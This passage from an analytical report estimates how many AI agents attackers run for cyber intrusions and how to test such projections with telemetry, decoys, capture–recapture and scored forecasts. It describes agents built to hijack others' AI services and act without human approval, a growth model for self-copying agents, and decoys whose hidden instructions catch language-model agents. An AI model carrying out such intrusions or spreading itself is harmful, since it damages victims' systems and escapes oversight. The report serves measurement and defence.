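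Computing power is less of a constraint. By the earlier calculation, 250,000 agents would need between 5,000 and 100,000 processors. Criminals would find it hard to rent 100,000 processors unnoticed, but they would mostly buy tokens from companies that already own the processors.

### Agents that don't cost the operator anything

Each figure so far is for an operator who pays for every hour an agent runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* describes an agent designed to run on other people's AI services, so that they would pay for its tokens. It was also designed to carry out up to 100,000 malicious actions without human approval. Researchers at the security company Symantec captured its instructions in the summer of 2026 using a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service.

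The decoy never ran the attacker's tools, so the case shows what somebody intended, not what the agent could do. If agents like this work, their number depends on how quickly they gain access to new services and how long they keep it, as with stolen accounts, and no longer on spending.

This estimate would not hold for agents that copy themselves, because their number could grow without any decision by an operator. Suppose each agent finds enough computing power to start one copy every five days, and the owners of the computers shut each agent down after ten days on average. The population would grow by about 10% a day and double every week, so a hundred agents would become about 2,000 in a month and, if nothing stopped them, more than two million in 100 days. If owners instead shut each agent down after four days on average, the population would halve every two weeks. The population grows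 if an agent copies itself, on average, more than once before someone removes it, so a slightly faster response by owners could turn growth into decline.

An explosion would eventually run out of machines. Large open-weight models need servers with many expensive processors, which few victims have, so an agent on an ordinary office computer would have to use a smaller model or connect to one running elsewhere. The campaigns seen so far keep the model on the attackers' side. Help Net Security reports that in the intrusions Kaspersky studied at educational institutions, the model ran on the attackers' server, and the program on the victim's machine contained no AI and only carried out commands. With this set-up, hijacking more machines gives attackers more places to work from but doesn't let them run more agents.

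### Worms that people build with AI

A worm could also do enormous damage while barely changing the number of agents. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines ordinary worms that people build with AI's help. One agent might be enough to help write such a worm. Because the worm needs no model once it is running, infecting hundreds of thousands of computers would add no agents.

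Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle is getting an "elite exploit", which spreads without anyone clicking on anything, gives the attacker extensive control and works on widely used software. The other steps are much easier. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published elite exploits developed by the US National Security Agency, and within two months attackers had used them in the WannaCry and NotPetya worms. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, but that worst-case versions could have caused around $100 billion. WannaCry, for instance, did less damage than it could have because it contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours.

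They also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Respondents considered a scenario in which AI models that anyone could download without safeguards enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months of full-time work. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was about three times higher than with no further progress in AI. Their median estimate of the expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

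The survey had only 17 to 21 respondents in each round, and Halstead and Righetti treat its results as orders of magnitude. It ran between July 2025 and January 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. They didn't think the threshold had been met, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, but they couldn't rule out that an open-weight model of the same quality would meet it. Kimi K3's results on simulated networks suggest the gap between open-weight models and Mythos may be closing.

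Because worms are possible, the number of agents is not a reliable measure of risk. A year in which attackers ran only 4,000 agents could still be the worst on record if one of them helped produce an elite exploit.

### Sudden changes in price or access

A large price change would shift every path. If an agent-hour cost a tenth as much as expected and operators spent the same amount, the central estimate for 2027 would rise from 50,000 agents to 500,000. If the developers of cheap models raised prices fivefold, perhaps because processors became scarce, it would fall to 10,000. But spending would change too. Cheaper agents make more targets profitable, so operators would probably spend more as the price fell, and the number of agents would grow more than tenfold. A price rise would make some operators quit.

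Withholding a leading closed model from sale would hardly change the total, because agents attacking small websites don't need one.

It would matter more if DeepSeek, Moonshot and the other developers of leading open-weight models stopped publishing new ones. Attackers would still have the existing models, but their agents would stop improving while system owners kept fixing the flaws those agents can find. Success rates would fall, the cost per break-in would rise, and the number of agents would probably decline over months or years.

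A theft would have the opposite effect if the model's files became public. Attackers would immediately gain a leading model that they could train not to refuse requests, and the usual lag of several months would disappear. Dean reports that in a poll at a November 2024 workshop, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading model from an American company before 2030. A state that stole one would have good reason to keep it to itself, though.

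Even then, the total number of agents might not change much at first. GPT-6 Astra cost about $10 an hour on AISI's hardest network. At that price, the average operator in the 2027 estimate could afford to run one agent for half of each day. Running a stolen model on rented processors could cost much less, but the operator would need enough processors to hold the model. Well-funded groups that want a few very good agents would benefit first, and operators running hundreds of cheap agents would have little reason to switch until the price fell.

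## How can a projection be tested against attack data?

Nobody keeps a list of the agents that attackers run. To check a projection such as 50,000 agents at the end of 2027, a forecaster has to use records that others collect for different purposes, such as protecting customers or closing abusive accounts. Each kind of record covers only some of the activity.

| Source | What it counts | What it misses |
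|---|---|---|
| Security companies' telemetry (activity records from customers' systems) | Intrusions on customers' systems | Organisations that don't buy the product, including many small ones |
| Model providers' abuse reports | Accounts that misuse the provider's own models | Other companies' models, and open-weight models on private servers |
| Exposed control panels | Operators' targets, instructions and sometimes their agents | Operators who secure their servers |
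| Honeypots (decoy systems) | Attempts on the decoys, including failed ones | Attacks on chosen targets |
| Exploited-flaw counts | Software flaws that attackers have used | How many attackers used each flaw, and on how many targets |
| Victim and police reports | Break-ins that somebody noticed and reported | Failed attempts, unnoticed break-ins and, often, whether AI was involved |

Telemetry gives the largest counts, but they depend on how far analysts have sifted the records. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, CrowdStrike's threat hunters identify more than 14 million events a day that deserve a closer look and send customers about 36,000 alerts a year, or one alert for roughly every 140,000 events. A company could honestly report either number as a measure of malicious activity.

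A model provider can monitor only its own service, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that attackers are already splitting operations across several models and companies, so no single provider can see all of the activity. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) partly avoids this problem by combining evidence from Google's Gemini models with investigations by Mandiant, its incident-response business. The combined evidence is useful for finding cases, but it is hard to calculate an attack rate from it because nobody knows what share of all attacks it covers.

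An exposed control panel can reveal more about one operator than any other source. CrowdStrike recovered agents' transcripts and target files from the Vapor Panda group's controller, which outsiders could reach only intermittently. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that neither CrowdStrike's report nor the press coverage the article drew on cites confirmation from a government or a victim.

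Victims can supply details that outsiders lack. iXBT.com's *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* (2026) reports that when attackers used agents against the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure in September 2026, the institute's staff took 19 minutes to detect the intrusion, 19 hours to prepare a first response and another nine hours to contain it. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the founder of OpenCode, an AI coding platform, said in October that an AI model had attacked its systems non-stop for 48 hours. Such accounts can include failed attempts, but each covers only one target.

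Once incident responders, the specialists whom victims call after a break-in, are fully booked, their caseload stops rising even if attacks keep increasing. Thoelcke (2026), in *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*, reports that customers without a standing contract now have to wait for help.

### What the 2026 figures count

CrowdStrike has published most of the industry-wide figures, but they measure different things. In the October 2026 report that Geller covers, an agentic campaign is one in which "AI agents make decisions and execute commands". This corresponds to AI-run and fully autonomous attacks in the terms used here.

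In a television interview that aired on 2 December, George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, said that almost half of the attacks the company had tracked in the previous month were "AI-assisted". Thoelcke does not define this looser term, which could include an attack in which someone used a chatbot to draft one email. A rough comparison suggests that it covers far more than agentic attacks. CrowdStrike counted 126 agentic attacks in October, and 36,000 alerts a year is about 3,000 a month, so agentic attacks would be around 4% of the total. The alert figure comes from an earlier period and one attack can cause several alerts, but neither seems likely to explain the whole gap between 4% and almost half.

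CrowdStrike's monthly figures also don't form a single trend, because some count attackers and others count attacks. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said in a broadcast interview, which Nicole wrote up, that the company had been tracking something like 26 "agentic adversaries", or attackers, in the 30 days before early September, more than in the whole year before that. The figures that Kapko reports, roughly 45 in September and 126 in October, are attacks, and one attacker can carry out many.

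It is unclear which dates the half-year figure covers. iXBT.com reports that CrowdStrike recorded three times as many intrusions involving AI agents in the second half of 2026 as in the first, but it published this in mid-November, before the second half was over. A CrowdStrike method note describes intelligence gathered between July 2025 and June 2026, so the comparison may cover that period instead. If so, the rise happened before the ARTEX framework came out in July 2026.

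CrowdStrike (2026) also found that detection leads triggered by AI agents grew at 2.5 times the rate of those triggered by people. If the human-triggered leads grew by 20%, the agent-triggered ones grew by 50%, to 1.5 times their earlier number rather than 2.5 times. Some of those agents may also be harmless, since customers' employees use coding agents whose behaviour can look suspicious.

Kurtz also said that attackers were using 12,000 "versions" of ARTEX. Check Point had found 1,608 ARTEX installations open to the internet. If a version means an installation, about one in seven was exposed, and that ratio would help researchers estimate how many operators they can't see. If it means a modified copy of the code, the 12,000 figure is little help in estimating how many people are running ARTEX.

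Google's figure is a count of zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix. SlashGear reports more than 20 in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month a year earlier. If zero-days still turned up independently at an average of eight a month, the chance of 20 or more in a month would be about one in 4,000, so the rise is probably real. But the count doesn't measure AI attacks. John Hultquist of Google said in Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) that for every zero-day his team can trace to AI there are probably many more, so the number traced is a minimum. The zero-day count is an even weaker guide to opportunistic attacks, which mostly use flaws that are already public.

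### Growth or better detection?

If a count grows by a factor of R in m months, its doubling time is

d = m / log<sub>2</sub>(R)

A threefold rise in six months means doubling every 3.8 months (6 / 1.585). If the rise continued, the count would grow ninefold in a year. CrowdStrike's other figures imply very different doubling times. CrowdStrike (2026) reported an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" during 2025, which means doubling every 13 months. The rise from 45 attacks in September to 126 in October means doubling every 20 days.

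The estimated doubling time also depends on the dates in the iXBT.com article. If CrowdStrike had compared six months with only the four months from July to October, three times as many intrusions in the shorter period would mean that intrusions doubled about every 2.2 months, assuming steady growth.

All of these calculations assume that analysts recognise the same share of agent-run intrusions throughout. If they don't, then

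observed growth = true growth × change in the share recognised

| Share recognised, first half-year | Share recognised, second half-year | True growth behind a threefold rise | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 1.5 times | 10 months |
| 30% | 30% | 3 times | 3.8 months |
| 40% | 20% | 6 times | 2.3 months |

The share probably rose in 2026, because analysts had seen few such attacks before and have since learned what the common frameworks leave behind. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* repeats CrowdStrike's advice to search for traces containing ARTEX's name. CrowdStrike published its report at the end of October, so security teams that followed the advice could recognise attacks in November that they would have missed earlier. The bottom row becomes more likely if attackers rename their tools or slow their agents down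 to look human.

CrowdStrike's annual subscription revenue rose by 27% in a year, or about 13% in six months. If the number of systems it monitors grew at the same rate, a threefold rise in its counts over six months would be about a 2.7-fold rise per system.

Security companies that have kept their old records could apply today's detection rules to them and publish detection counts for both periods, each divided by the number of systems monitored at the time. This would remove the effect of analysts learning what to look for, but it would still miss agents that leave no trace in the records.

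### Telling an agent from a person or a script

A high command rate rules out a person typing the commands. A hacker at a keyboard rarely exceeds 40 commands an hour, while an agent used by Vault Panda, another Chinese-linked group, ran 1,100 in 58 minutes, according to Nicole. But an ordinary script, which carries out a fixed list of commands, can be just as fast.

Most scripts cannot adapt when a defence blocks them. iXBT.com reports that in the Argentine medical campaign, the agent changed its approach 29 seconds after a defence blocked its first attempt. A person would seldom react that quickly, and a script could do so only if its author had prepared for that obstacle. In another case, recorded by an Amazon decoy, an agent ran a whole attack in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. It produced 94 events, about one every eight seconds, without a syntax error. The lack of typing mistakes is evidence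 against a person, but not against a script.

The best evidence that an attacker used an AI agent is a transcript of the model's output, which investigators usually get only from an exposed server or a model provider. The victim's machine may hold very little evidence, as in the intrusions Kaspersky studied at educational institutions, where the model ran on the attackers' server. Investigators then have to infer an agent's involvement from the timing and choice of commands.

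Analysts could count the same case as either an agent-run intrusion or a human intrusion with an agent in the later stages. Help Net Security reports that the attackers broke in by hand, explored for about a day and went quiet for two weeks before they installed the agent. Chinese-language comments in the scripts and server restarts during business hours also pointed to a human operator.

No security company has published an error rate for these judgements. Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that almost nothing is known about attacking agents' signatures and behaviour, and that policymakers have no empirical basis for assessing the threat.

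### Decoys

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, made an early attempt to count AI agents. In *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Volkov describe a decoy server with hidden instructions that a language model might follow but a script would ignore. They also timed the responses, because a model can answer faster than a person can read and type. In about three months, the decoy recorded more than eight million attack attempts and only eight possible AI agents. Palisade later counted two as confirmed.

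Such small numbers are very sensitive to false alarms. Suppose that agents make eight of eight million attempts, and that the test wrongly flags one in every 100,000 of the others. It would produce about 80 false alarms and at most eight correct detections. If agents made 8,000 of the attempts, the same 80 false alarms would hardly matter. An uncorrected count would therefore overstate early numbers and understate later growth. Newer models may also be better at ignoring hidden instructions, in which case the same decoy would miss more of them.

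Other decoys have followed, including a Symantec decoy that captured an agent's instructions in the summer of 2026 and Amazon decoys that recorded ARTEX agents that autumn. Neither company has published an estimate of the number of agents on the internet. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that existing honeypot operators start collecting data on agents and that governments fund research into decoys designed for agents.

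A well-designed network of decoys could test a projection directly. Suppose 50,000 agents attack a pool of ten million similar websites, each agent working alone and spending ten hours per attempt. They would start 5,000 attempts an hour, or 3.6 million a month, which is 0.36 per website. Researchers with 1,000 decoys in that pool would expect about 360 attempts a month on them. The low path for the end of 2027, with 2,000 agents, would produce about 14 attempts a month on the decoys, and the high path, with 1.3 million agents, would produce about 9,400.

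These numbers differ so much that researchers could tell the paths apart with even a crude network of decoys, provided that attackers choose decoys about as often as real websites. That condition is hard to meet because attackers can be selective. The Cairn operator targeted online shops in four countries, so a decoy that looked like a dental practice would have recorded nothing. The mix of decoys would need to roughly match the mix of real businesses, and researchers would also have to measure how long attempts last.

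### Estimating the operators nobody has found

About half of the uncertainty in the 2027 estimate comes from the number of operators. That number could be estimated with capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. The method also works with two investigators' lists of attackers, where the attackers on both lists correspond to the marked fish that are caught again.

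In an invented example, one investigator has identified 40 operators and another has identified 30. Six appear on both lists. The first investigator's list therefore includes six of the second's 30, or 20%. If it also includes 20% of all operators, there are 40 / 0.2 = 200 in total. In general,

N ≈ n<sub>1</sub> × n<sub>2</sub> / m

where n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub> are the lengths of the lists and m is the overlap. Together the two investigators have found 64 operators, so about 136 remain unseen.

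The estimate is very sensitive to the overlap. With four operators in common it would be 300, and with eight it would be 150. A common correction for small samples, due to the statistician Douglas Chapman, adds one to each number and subtracts one from the result:

(40 + 1) × (30 + 1) / (6 + 1) − 1 ≈ 181

Matching the lists is also difficult because security companies use different names for the same group. If the investigators missed two of the six matches, their estimate would rise from 200 to 300.

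Real lists of campaigns are still too short to give a reliable estimate of the total from their overlap. iTnews counts three prominent ARTEX campaigns that researchers disclosed in October 2026. CrowdStrike found two and Microsoft found the third. Because the two lists don't overlap, the simple formula divides by zero, while Chapman's formula gives a total of five campaigns. Check Point has since described three others, so there were at least six.

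The most serious problem, which longer lists wouldn't fix, is that investigators tend to find the same careless people, such as the four attackers whose frameworks CrowdStrike found in open directories. Suppose there are really 1,000 operators, of whom 200 are careless, and both investigators search only for exposed servers. The first finds 20% of the careless operators (40), the second finds 15% (30), and by chance six (3%) are on both lists. These are the same numbers as before, so the formula again gives 200, which is the correct number of careless operators but leaves out the other 800.

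If one investigator mostly reads Chinese-language forums and the other mostly reads Russian ones, their lists will hardly overlap even if together they have found nearly everybody, and the estimate will be far too high.

Investigators can reduce this error by comparing sources that miss operators for different reasons. Suppose a network of decoys records 100 of the 1,000 operators, catching careful and careless ones at the same 10% rate. About four of the 40 on the first investigator's list should be among them. The estimate is then 100 × 40 / 4 = 1,000, which is right even though the first list contains only careless people, because only one list has to be a fair sample. Matching operators across the two lists could also be fairly easy, because the target list on an operator's exposed server would include the decoy's address.

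### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

CrowdStrike considers it almost certain that agent-run intrusions will increase over the next 12 months. That forecast would be correct whether the October count of 126 rose to 127 or to 12,600. The estimate of 50,000 agents is also hard to test, because its range runs from 2,000 to 1.3 million and few results would fall outside it. A testable projection needs a number, a date, a definition of what is counted and a source for checking the result. It should also specify what happens if the source stops publishing, which is usually that the projection is dropped.

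Four examples:

1. By 31 December 2027, a named investigator publishes logs or a provider's records showing at least 1,000 agents at work at the same moment for one criminal operator. Tests by AI companies don't count.
2. CrowdStrike counts at least 500 agentic attacks in October 2027, using the definition that gave 126 in October 2026.
3. A network of decoy websites records at least five times as many agent attempts per decoy in January 2028 as in January 2027, using the same method of identifying agents.
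4. By 30 June 2028, an investigator documents one operator whose agents tried at least 20,000 organisations within 30 days.

If the first prediction came true, it would favour fast growth, because the Cairn campaign probably had 15 to 50 attempts under way at once and 1,000 agents would cost about $200 an hour at 20 cents each. If it failed, that would be only weak evidence for slow growth, because an operator with 1,000 agents may not get caught.

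The second statement separates the two better. Doubling every 3.8 months would take the count from 126 to about 1,130 in a year, while doubling every 13 months would take it to about 240. If the number of operators quadruples, as on the central path, and each makes as many attacks as before, the count would be about 500. Better detection would also raise the count, so the third statement holds the method and the number of decoys constant. Under those conditions, the central path implies about a sevenfold rise, and less than a doubling would be evidence for slow growth. Meeting the fourth statement would require about 12 times the Cairn operator's pace and cost $100,000 at $5 an attempt.

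Forecasters then give each statement a probability. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the average of

(p − o)<sup>2</sup>

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the statement came true and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The score rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes that something has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.25 for claiming 90%.

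The table scores two invented forecasters on an invented set of outcomes.

| Statement | Expects slow growth | Expects fast growth | Outcome | Penalty, slow | Penalty, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 agents at once | 20% | 70% | True | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| 500 attacks in a month | 15% | 75% | True | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Fivefold rise at decoys | 10% | 60% | False | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 20,000 organisations in 30 days | 10% | 60% | False | 0.01 | 0.36 |
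| Average | | | | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The fast-growth forecaster does better than the slow-growth one, but only narrowly beats someone who answered 50% every time. To measure how strongly the evidence favors fast growth over slow, we can multiply the probabilities each forecaster gave to what happened. The products are 0.084 for fast growth and 0.024 for slow, a ratio of about 3.5 to one. The real ratio is probably closer to one, because the statements tend to come true or fail together and so don't count as four separate pieces of evidence.

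Which predictions came true can matter more than the overall score. In this example, security companies counted many more attacks, but attempts on decoys didn't rise fivefold. Analysts could have become better at recognising agents, or attackers could have moved from attacking whatever was exposed to choosing specific targets. Applying the 2027 detection rules to the 2026 records would help show which explanation is right.
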